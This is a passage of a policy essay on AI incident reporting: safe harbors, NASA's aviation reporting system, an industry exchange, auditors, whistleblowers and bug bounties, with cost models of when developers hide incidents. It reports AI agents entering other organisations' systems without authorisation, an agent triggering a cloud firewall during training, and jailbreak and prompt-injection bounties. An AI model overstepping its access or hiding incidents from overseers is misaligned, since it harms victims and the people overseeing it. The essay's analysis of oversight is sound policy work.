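The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives a safe harbor to companies that share information about hacking. It protects them from lawsuits when they follow the Act's rules for sharing signs of an attack, or ways of defending against one, with each other or with the government. CNA notes that it also protects some kinds of defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance laws. This second protection is unusual because it removes a legal reason not to look for attacks.

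The Act has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The first lapse came during the government shutdown of 2025. In late November 2026 the Act was in force again under a temporary extension due to end on 11 December. A defence bill that the House has passed would extend it through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

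Supporters of the Act say its lapse could discourage companies from sharing what they know about breaches and threats. However, the Internet Governance Project's *defending cyberspace rethinking cybersecurity production in the frontier era* (2026) describes a stark mismatch between Washington's enthusiasm for the Act and its practical results. Some evidence supports this view. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, when the legal protections were fully in force. Even if companies need legal protection to share information, it evidently wasn't enough to keep them sharing at the same rate.

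The Act would do little for a developer whose own agent had misbehaved. It would give the developer some protection for sharing technical details of the attack, but not for the break-in itself, and a victim could still sue over the damage.

Gold Eagle, a government program the administration announced in July 2026, has no equivalent statute. It lets AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators voluntarily share software flaws that AI systems discover. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, argues that companies will hesitate to take part unless Congress gives them protections like those in the 2015 Act. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that questions about liability and confidentiality were still open as the program started up. But a software flaw is often somebody else's mistake,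 so a developer that reports one may gain credit for it and has much less to fear than when it reports that its own model escaped a test.

### The cost that a waived fine leaves behind

None of these AI proposals would clearly spare a developer the cost of a pause or an access restriction. The Lummis bill deals with lawsuits, the ROOT CAUSE Act with the legal use of a board's findings, and the November relief with enforcement by federal agencies. GovAI's proposal is paired with a duty to fix the failure. Leaving the cost of safeguards in place is defensible, since a safeguard protects people and a fine mostly doesn't, but it limits what the proposals can achieve.

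The example of the developer with a $50 million safeguard shows how much it limits them. Suppose the developer also faces a $15 million fine for the incident itself, however the incident comes to light, and that a safe harbor waives this fine for anyone who reports. Outsiders still have a 0.2 chance of discovering a hidden incident, and the penalty for concealment is still $20 million. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, after it has found an incident are:

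| | Hide it | Report it without a safe harbor | Report it with a safe harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The incident triggers a $50 million safeguard | 17 | 65 | 50 |
| The incident triggers no safeguard | 7 | 15 | 0 |

The developer hides an incident if a safeguard follows, even with the safe harbor, but the safe harbor leads it to report an incident if no safeguard follows. It also has good reason to monitor, because never finding such an incident would cost it $17 million on average, including $10 million of damage to its own business, while finding and reporting one would cost nothing. With a 0.16 chance of finding an incident, monitoring is worth $2.72 million to the developer and costs $1 million.

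A safe harbor from fines and lawsuits is therefore best suited to near misses and to incidents too small to set off a trigger. The FAA's immunity worked on such events, and most of the companies that used the Audit Policy disclosed violations that were cheap to correct. These reports could be very useful to an AI regulator, because they may reveal a fault before it causes serious harm. But the developer needs to know in advance whether an incident will set off a trigger. If a regulator might order a pause after reading a report of a near miss, the developer has to count part of the $50 million as a cost of reporting. With these numbers, even a 20 per cent chance of a pause adds $10 million, which is enough to make hiding the near miss cheaper again.

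## Outside collection and independent detection

A developer that fears a pause may still describe an incident to somebody who can't order a pause. A third-party collector receives or gathers reports and is neither the reporting organisation nor the authority that can punish it, so telling it the truth is less frightening. A developer may also come forward if somebody else is likely to find the incident anyway. An independent detector makes that more likely because it finds incidents without the developer's help. American aviation has used both, and its collector received more reports once a detector was working.

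### Why NASA collects the reports

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to other airlines.

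In 1975 the FAA set up a reporting program that offered limited immunity, as its 1968 near-collision scheme had. But pilots and controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that wrote and enforced the rules. Within months the FAA agreed to let NASA collect the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but has no authority over pilots or airlines. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976.

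Each report form has a strip for the sender's name and telephone number. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, mail it back as proof of filing and keep no copy, so nobody can later make NASA reveal the name. However, NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA's rules forbid the agency to use any other report to punish the sender.

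In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes an incident he reported himself. He had flown through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction, and he thought he had been cleared to enter when he had been told to stay out. The incident had no consequences. A radar operator could have seen that his plane was in the wrong place, but only Accascina could explain why, and that explanation might prevent a collision elsewhere.

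The FAA may still learn of a violation from radar or a controller. It can then record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they filed a report with NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also doesn't cover anyone whom the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

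This makes filing a report a kind of free insurance. The waiver is worth nothing to a pilot whom the FAA never catches, because NASA doesn't tell the FAA who has reported. For a pilot whom a suspension would cost $5,000, the waiver is worth $50 if the FAA has a 1 per cent chance of learning of the mistake by itself, and $1,000 if the chance is 20 per cent.

A report to NASA also triggers no action against the pilot, and this would appeal to an AI developer more than the waiver. In the earlier example, reporting an incident to a collector that removed the developer's name would cost the developer nothing, instead of $50 million. But nobody would impose the safeguard either, because such a collector can warn the industry about a fault but can't make the developer that reported it stop work.

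### What two million reports can't measure

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe NASA's system as the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. It has received over 2 million reports, including about 100,000 a year recently. NASA publishes the anonymous reports in a database and uses them for safety alerts and a bulletin that any pilot can read.

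NASA warns that the number of reports gives only a minimum for how often something happens. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more people have heard about the waiver.

Researchers need a second source to estimate how many incidents a reporting system misses. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reaching the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent that others had filed.

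A second source would be just as useful for AI. Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents in a year, and outside researchers working separately find 20, including 10 that are also on the developer's list. The developer caught half of the incidents the researchers found. If it was equally good at catching the others, its 40 reports were half of the total, and about 80 incidents occurred. The true number is probably higher, because incidents that are easy for outsiders to notice tend to be easy for the developer to notice too. Even a rough estimate like this would be hard to make from the developer's reports alone.

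### The snitch patch

Until the 1980s, the FAA depended on controllers and their supervisors to report most controller errors. It then added software to the computers at its en route centres, which guide planes between airports. The software recorded an error whenever two planes came closer than the rules allowed, and controllers nicknamed it the snitch patch.

Michal Tamuz found in a 1987 article, *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting*, that voluntary reports to NASA rose after automatic detection began, even though a computer was already gathering the same information. The computer sent its findings to the FAA, which could punish people, and a report to NASA protected them from punishment. Automatic detection made that protection more valuable. The software also couldn't distinguish controllers' errors from pilots' errors, so both groups had a reason to file.

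Air traffic was growing in those years, which would have produced more reports by itself, so the software may not explain the whole increase. But the result fits the finding that American factories disclosed more environmental violations after recent inspections. In both cases, people became more willing to report problems they already knew about. Neither case shows that outside detection makes an organisation look harder for problems it doesn't know about, although the earlier model predicts this if outside discovery is likely enough.

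The snitch patch didn't cover the facilities that guide planes near airports, where managers still decided whether an error had occurred. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that managers at the facility serving Dallas/Fort Worth had deliberately misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording them as pilots' mistakes or as non-events. Of the 62, 52 were controllers' errors and ten were less serious lapses.

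An earlier investigation had found that managers at the same facility had failed for years to investigate suspected errors properly, so few were recorded. Once the FAA insisted on proper investigations, the managers kept their error counts down by blaming pilots. Anne Whiteman, a controller at the facility, had reported the problem both times. The FAA afterwards sped up its plans to detect errors automatically at facilities of this type.

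Better detection therefore achieves little if the people whose record is at stake still classify each event. An AI developer could blame a break-in on a customer's instructions or a contractor's faulty test, sometimes correctly, and outsiders would need to see the underlying logs to know whether it was right. The managers at Dallas/Fort Worth worked for the FAA, so a government agency can be as tempted as a company to misclassify errors that would count against it.

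### SAFE and its missing NASA

The most developed proposal for an outside collector of AI incident reports comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations. On 4 August 2026 the alliance invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), which also cites NASA's system as an example to learn from.

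According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. Certain near misses would count too. Under the draft, events are reportable regardless of intent, and a company must report a break-in even if its model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic's July break-ins would clearly have been reportable.

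A member would notify the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, it would publish its preliminary findings within 30 days and give an update on repairs within 90. If there were credible evidence that customers' data had been exposed, it would tell those customers within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The confidential reports would go to SAFE itself, which would look for recurring failures and recommend controls. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation says SAFE would be governed independently, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling its findings. But Accascina points out that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, and the draft provides for nothing similar.

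SAFE would resemble NASA in having no power to punish its members. However, an exchange built around companies may include a reporting company's rivals, customers and victims. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal a few weeks after being attacked by OpenAI's agents. If OpenAI joined, it would be reporting its next incident to an exchange in which a company it had harmed played a part. Strict rules on who may read the reports could reduce this problem, though members would have to trust the staff who applied them.

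SAFE also offers no safe harbor. TinyFish (2026), a company that builds AI agents, notes that the draft lists nine kinds of evidence to preserve after a reportable event, including prompts, permissions and records of human approval. TinyFish also quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a plaintiff's lawyer could ask a court for the same evidence. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But Nvidia is one of the proposal's sponsors, and companies that dislike the terms can stay out. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance.

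A developer could also join SAFE without looking for incidents. The duty to report continued probing begins when the operator suspects something, and an operator that doesn't read its logs won't suspect anything. The duty to preserve evidence begins after a reportable event, so a developer that hasn't noticed one may delete its records on the usual schedule.

Justin Boitano, another Nvidia executive, compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison is good, but it supports a stronger rule than the draft's. The law requires a flight recorder to run on every flight, including uneventful ones. Accident investigators read the recorders, whereas NASA relies on written accounts from people who already know that something went wrong.

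### Reporting to a regulator or to somebody else

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides. Reports that companies had to file by law generally went to regulators and could lead to penalties or orders. Agencies without regulatory power usually ran systems meant for learning, which didn't punish anyone. Few systems pursued both enforcement and learning, because people won't file many voluntary reports if doing so exposes them to fines.

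If a rule ties safeguards to incidents, reports must go to someone who knows which developer had the incident and has the power to act, usually a regulator. Near-miss reports can go to a collector, since nobody needs to impose a safeguard after each one. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, similarly argues that voluntary channels generally suit lower-risk events better, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to obey those triggers, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the argument is sound for any developer that expects a pause to follow a near-miss report.

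Developers could exploit this division of events. Wei and Heim describe state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if the data were encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when the thieves had taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. An AI developer could similarly send an awkward incident to the confidential channel by calling it a near miss. The collector would need a rule for such cases, but any rule that let it pass a report to the regulator would make developers more cautious about what they told it.

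Wei and Heim note that a regulator may avoid soliciting incident reports if it thinks they will reflect badly on its performance. An agency outside the regulatory system is better protected from this pressure, though it may have to rely on persuasion to get reports.

The Federal Railroad Administration also asked NASA to run a confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies agreed to take part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. NASA was equally independent in both industries, so independence alone can't explain its success with pilots. The FAA had involved pilots and others in designing the aviation system from early on, and it could protect them from a punishment they feared.

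AI developers may be even harder to recruit. Wei and Heim cite developers' rivalry and reluctance to share technical details. They also note that labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs, and that the AI industry has almost no unions. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database lack the industry's support and often omit the details engineers would need to learn from an incident.

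Anonymity is also much harder to provide in a small industry. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Anyone who knew the field could probably guess which company had written a detailed account of an agent's behaviour in a training run. Removing enough details to prevent this might leave too little for others to learn from. The collector could instead take reports from individual employees, as NASA does. An engineer might describe a near miss that the company's lawyers would prefer to leave out, but if few colleagues knew about it, the company could still work out who had reported it.

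### Who is in a position to see an AI incident

A victim can see damage to its own systems, and users can see a product misbehave, but they may not know whose model was responsible, as Hugging Face's experience showed. Users tend to complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and 10 per cent a government agency. A business that builds services on another company's model may therefore be the first to hear about an incident.

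Many models run on computers rented from cloud providers, which can notice strange network traffic or unexpected use of their machines. The Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when its cloud service's firewall raised an alarm. The team first assumed an ordinary security breach. It traced the activity to its own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with its training records, as Justin Philip Flores recounted in a comment below Accascina's article. Network monitoring can therefore catch an incident during training. But the cloud service and the training team belonged to the same group of companies, and outsiders learned of the incident because the team mentioned it in a research paper.

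An independent cloud provider could notice such traffic without relying on the developer's goodwill, but it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. A leading AI developer is an enormous customer. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose money on its investment if a pause hurt the company it had backed.

Independent researchers can test products on sale and search public websites for traces of agents, as Transluce did. Developers can make this risky. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

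Government institutes can test models before release and publish what they find, as the UK AI Security Institute did in August. They see how a model behaves in their own tests, but usually not what the developer's agents are doing day to day. How closely they look also matters. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of agents, told AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator has to read every step to find serious mistakes the agent made along the way.

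Only someone with access to a company's records can look for incidents inside it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That month six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. They later agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA (2026). By the same date they were to announce how they would check that their models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

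The auditors could be the best placed to find hidden incidents if they are allowed to read raw logs, but poorly placed if they see only summaries the company prepares. They will also start without a common standard to measure against, because the companies gave themselves until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. The companies aim to have independent board committees review compliance by that date.

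### Who pays, who grants access and who can end it

Calling a detector independent says little until one knows who could stop it from looking or reporting. The arrangements differ a good deal:

| Detector | What it can examine | Who pays | Who can cut off its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own systems | The victim | Nobody at the developer |
| Cloud provider | Traffic and use of its machines | The developer, as a customer | The developer, by moving its work |
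| Independent researcher | Products on sale and public websites | Usually grants | The developer, for its products |
| Government institute | Models in its own tests | Taxpayers | Its government, or a developer that cooperates voluntarily |
| Embedded evaluator | Records that the developer opens | Depends on the agreement | The developer |
| Accord auditor | Records that the developer opens | The developer, if it hires the auditor | The developer |

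The outside groups that could see the most inside a company are also the easiest for it to shut out. AP reported that AI companies can limit the access of the evaluation firms they work with and can go without their evaluations. Payment is only part of the problem. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models and internal records. An evaluator that publishes a damaging finding may not be invited back, and its managers know this when deciding what to publish.

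Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when 59 per cent did. In an experiment on a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

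A regulator could copy this for AI by collecting a fee from all the signatories, choosing each company's auditor and rechecking some of the work. But an inspector can repeat a smokestack reading far more easily than a search through hundreds of millions of transcripts. Companies would also want assurances that auditors they didn't choose would protect their trade secrets. Still, assigning auditors would remove an auditor's fear of losing the client, which is probably the strongest reason to overlook an incident.

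Publicly funded testers depend on the government instead. AP reported in November 2026 that the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. AP based its account on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress had asked why. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

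Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. Both could be right. In June, a government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, which showed that the government might act severely on modest evidence. Developers could therefore fear that officials would exaggerate findings as well as suppress them. Informal supervision makes both kinds of interference hard to detect, because nobody outside can tell which findings the White House saw first or what it asked the staff to change. Regular publication would be the best evidence against interference, but the center had stopped publishing.

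### Incidents that leave no outside trace

Most of these detectors can't see incidents that happen during training or stay inside the developer's network. Even a government institute that tests the finished model may find no sign of them.

In the earlier model, this means the chance of outside discovery, q, is close to zero. A penalty for concealment then has almost no effect, because the developer multiplies it by the chance of having to pay. If q is zero, a developer loses $10 million from damage to its business if it never finds an incident, pays $50 million for the safeguard if it finds and reports one, and pays nothing if it finds one and stays silent. It will therefore monitor, repair the fault and tell nobody. The public benefits from the repair, but other developers with the same fault don't learn about it.

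A little outside detection can make this worse. Suppose an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of discovering an internal incident, and the penalty for concealment is $250 million. Hiding an incident then costs the developer $30 million on average and reporting it still costs $50 million, but never finding it costs only $17 million. The developer does best by not monitoring, so a fault it would have repaired in secret remains. With these numbers, monitoring costs the developer more than it saves whenever the chance of discovery is between about 1.6 per cent and 66 per cent.

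An auditor is unlikely to find two-thirds of the incidents in a large company's records. But an auditor inside the company can determine whether it is looking for incidents, which outsiders can't. The auditor can check that logs exist, that they cover training as well as finished products, and that somebody reads them. The auditor can also plant a harmless test event and see whether the monitors catch it. If the penalty for ignorance applied only to developers that failed such checks, developers would no longer be better off not looking.

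## Paying for reports

An auditor can show that a developer isn't looking for incidents, but can't make it want to find any. A government or an industry fund might create that incentive by paying for reports. The effect would depend on who received the money. Paying the developer can influence whether it looks for incidents, counts them and reports them, because it makes all three decisions and bears the cost of the safeguard. Paying employees mainly affects reporting, since most can report only what they already see at work. Paying outsiders gets other people to look, but it encourages the developer to look only when the developer expects those outsiders to find incidents.

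### The price of a sick sheep

Governments have long paid farmers to report diseased animals. Scrapie is a fatal nervous system disease of sheep that can take years to cause symptoms. From 1952 to 1992, the US Department of Agriculture tried to eradicate it by buying infected sheep. A farmer who suspected a ewe had scrapie could report her and take the payment, keep her for breeding, or send her to slaughter without reporting her.

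Kuchler and Hamm (2000), in *Animal disease incidence and indemnity eradication programs*, compared the number of confirmed cases with the maximum payment relative to the market price of lambs. In most years, a 1 per cent rise in this relative payment led to about 1.75 per cent more confirmed cases in the short run. By the same estimates, a lasting 10 per cent rise would produce about 18 per cent more cases at first and 38 per cent more eventually. Cases declined between 1962 and 1977 as the payment lost value relative to lambs. They rose for more than a decade after the government increased the maximum from $90 to $300 a head.

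In 1993 the government offered the payment one last time. Confirmed cases that year were more than double the number in the previous year or in any of the next few years. The disease develops so slowly that its actual prevalence is unlikely to have doubled and halved that quickly. Farmers were probably looking harder or reporting sheep they already suspected, though the figures don't show which.

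From 1957 to 1964 and from 1976 to 1982, the government destroyed the whole flock after a confirmed case. If the farmer had bought the infected sheep, it also destroyed the flock the sheep came from. Kuchler and Hamm assumed that this made other farmers wary of trading with anyone who reported. Even in those years, cases rose by about 1.55 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in the payment. The difference from other years is small and statistically uncertain, but the result suggests that payments can still work when reports have harsh consequences.

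The program didn't eradicate scrapie, and officials couldn't tell from a rising number of cases whether the disease was spreading or farmers were finding more of it. Kuchler and Hamm proposed that officials treat a fall in reports as good news only if the relative payment had stayed the same or risen. Similarly, if AI incident reports fell after a government made the safeguards that reports trigger more expensive, the fall would be poor evidence that AI had become safer.

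### Payments that make farmers careless

Compensation can also weaken the incentive to prevent disease. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) models a farmer who first decides how much to spend on keeping disease out and then, if the herd becomes infected anyway, whether to report it.

Suppose a farm normally makes $100,000 a year, and keeping disease out costs $5,000. If the government covers every loss from an outbreak, a farmer who takes no precautions makes $100,000 whether or not the herd falls ill. A careful farmer whose herd stays healthy makes $95,000.

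Gramig and colleagues concluded that a single payment can't reliably encourage both prevention and reporting. They proposed covering only part of the loss and fining farmers caught hiding an infection. The payment would generally be less generous if much of the herd was infected, since that suggests the farmer took few precautions. Highly contagious diseases can spread even through a carefully run farm, so they suggested more generous rules for those.

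The United States based compensation on the value of a healthy animal, which Gramig and colleagues warned might even give farmers a reason to let their animals become infected. Belgium and the Netherlands had stopped paying for dead animals and paid only part of the value of sick ones, so a farmer lost money by waiting to report.

In this model, farmers know when their herds are infected, so the fine encourages them to report infections but not to look for them. Like the earlier penalty for concealment, such a fine would leave an AI developer with a reason to avoid detecting incidents.

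The source of the money also matters. Until 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency had to compensate owners of pesticides that it banned in an emergency. Kuchler and Hamm pointed out that an agency may look less hard for dangers if it has to pay the industry when it finds them. Nobody knows whether the EPA banned fewer pesticides as a result. If a government compensated AI developers for pauses, a separate fund would be safer than the regulator's own budget.

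### Bonuses for near misses and hazards

Some employers reward staff for reporting near misses or hazards. Workers then gain by speaking up, which avoids the main fault of bonuses for low injury rates. The evidence that these rewards work is encouraging but limited, partly because employers tend to introduce them along with other changes.

Nurses at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston tried a program that renamed near misses "good catches". Teams competed to report them, hospital leaders recognised the best, and staff could report anonymously. Mick, Wood and Massey found in 2007 that reports of potential errors had increased more than tenfold. It isn't clear how much the competition, the anonymity and the friendlier name each contributed, and more reports don't prove that fewer patients were harmed.

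In 1987, Fox, Hopkins and Anger published a longer study of two open-pit mines in the American West. Miners earned trading stamps, exchangeable for goods, by avoiding injuries and by making safety suggestions that the mine adopted. They lost stamps if they or others in their group were injured or failed to report an accident. Lost-time injuries and the costs of accidents fell sharply and stayed low for years, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps. But because the scheme rewarded both low injury numbers and useful suggestions, the study can't show which reward helped, or how many injuries the miners hid despite the penalty for not reporting.

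An AI developer could pay engineers for near misses they find in its logs, which would encourage them to search for near misses as well as report them. This would cost the developer little if near misses had no regulatory consequences. But if a near miss could lead to a pause, the developer would have less reason to offer the bonus, or could offer it and then classify few events as near misses.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

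Employees who want to report something their employer wants kept quiet risk much more than a bonus. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

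California's SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the protections. The final text covers employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who sees an agent misbehave may not qualify.

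The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow these protections are. California officials said that OpenAI didn't have to report it, so keeping it secret wouldn't have violated the reporting duty. An employee who revealed a similar hidden breach could rely on SB 53 only by showing that it pointed to a catastrophic risk.

Federal law has no equivalent for AI employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill's "substantial and specific" danger standard to California's because an employee wouldn't have to foresee a catastrophe or identify a broken law. Remedies for retaliation would include reinstatement, back pay and damages.

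In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass it, it will expire in early January and someone would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will then control both chambers. This may not hurt the bill's chances, because it has sponsors from both parties.

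Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could displace California's whistleblower protections. According to the office of one of its sponsors, the bill would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft package the bill came from had its own whistleblower protections. If Congress replaced the state laws but left those protections out, employees in California could lose some of their current protections.

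Protection from retaliation also doesn't make managers act on a warning. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision of model tests, and that executives had set the warnings aside to keep to the release timetable. This is close to deciding not to look for problems, though the reported motive was to avoid delay rather than to keep better oversight from finding something.

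Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would pay people for reporting incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found some evidence that large rewards encourage employees to reveal fraud. In their sample, employees revealed 41 per cent of the corporate frauds in health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Employees revealed 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

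It would be hard to pay whistleblowers a percentage for reporting AI incidents, because a pause costs the developer money without raising any that a whistleblower could share. A government could instead offer a fixed sum, or pay the reward out of the penalty for concealing the incident.

Large rewards might also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. Suppose the rewards raise the chance that a hidden incident is exposed from 0.2 to 0.6 in the earlier example, and the penalty for concealment is $20 million. Hiding an incident would then cost the developer $42 million on average, which is still less than the $50 million cost of reporting it but more than the $24 million cost of never finding it. A developer that had been finding faults and repairing them in secret would stop monitoring, since its staff can't expose an incident that nobody has found.

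To prevent this, a law could protect and reward employees who report that a developer isn't keeping logs or isn't reading them. The law would ideally name these failures explicitly, since an engineer might struggle to prove that an unread log was a substantial and specific danger.

### What AI bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw in a company's product and report it privately. AI developers run bounties for ordinary security flaws and for jailbreaks. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past new protections, and paid $55,000 in total to four people who completed all eight levels of the challenge. That May it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a model to answer many questions about making weapons of mass destruction.

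OpenAI raised the maximum reward in its security program to $100,000 in March 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what its models say. Later that year it offered $25,000 for one prompt that could get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions about biological dangers. In March 2026 it opened a separate program for safety problems, such as text on a web page that reliably takes control of a user's agent, but that program also excluded general jailbreaks.

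Google began a reward program for its AI products in October 2025, offering up to $30,000. The largest rewards were for reports of attacks that could make a product take unauthorised actions, and well-written or original reports could earn extra. Google excluded jailbreaks from this program too, and asked users to report harmful answers through the product itself.

These programs pay researchers for demonstrating flaws in a product, and generally not for finding out what a developer's agents have already done, so bounties would do little to uncover incidents like those Anthropic found in its old test records.

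A successful bounty submission also usually isn't an incident. A researcher who gets a model to describe a weapon in a controlled test has harmed nobody, and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so SB 53 wouldn't normally require a report. The finding could still affect a safeguard under a company's own framework. Anthropic's framework, for example, required the company to find and fix jailbreaks quickly for its more capable models, and a serious jailbreak would be evidence that its protections weren't good enough.

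The June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Anthropic said the evidence it had received concerned a possible narrow jailbreak. A developer might now worry that paying someone to find a jailbreak could lead to a restriction. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the results secret. OpenAI's biology bounty required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. There is a good reason for secrecy here, since publishing a working method could help someone make a weapon. But it also leaves the developer to decide whether anyone else learns what the outsider found.

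A government could pay for the same work and receive the findings itself. It could pay researchers far less than a safeguard costs, because they don't bear that cost. Their work would also make outside discovery more likely, which would give developers more reason to look for flaws in finished products.

### Junk reports, staged incidents and small rewards

Rewards attract people who want the money but have found nothing useful. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty at the end of January 2026 after receiving many worthless submissions, some written with AI. The volunteers who maintained the program had to read every submission, although its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated in July 2025 that only about 5 per cent of that year's submissions had identified real vulnerabilities.

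The usual remedy is to pay only after someone confirms the problem is real, and to pay more for serious problems. The mines similarly rewarded only the suggestions they adopted. But if a developer judges reports about its own AI, it can avoid counting an incident by rejecting the report. An independent judge would be more reliable, and could reduce junk reports by limiting submissions from people whose earlier reports were worthless.

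More dangerously, people may create the events they are paid to report, or let them continue. In 2017 Italian police accused 15 volunteer firefighters in Sicily of arranging false emergency calls, and in some cases starting fires, because they earned about €10 an hour for responding. Kuchler and Hamm considered whether farmers might breed sheep for scrapie, but thought it unlikely because even scientists didn't know how the disease spread. Engineers know much more than that about how to make an AI agent misbehave, so one who earned a bonus for near misses could give an agent too much access and wait for it to do something reportable.

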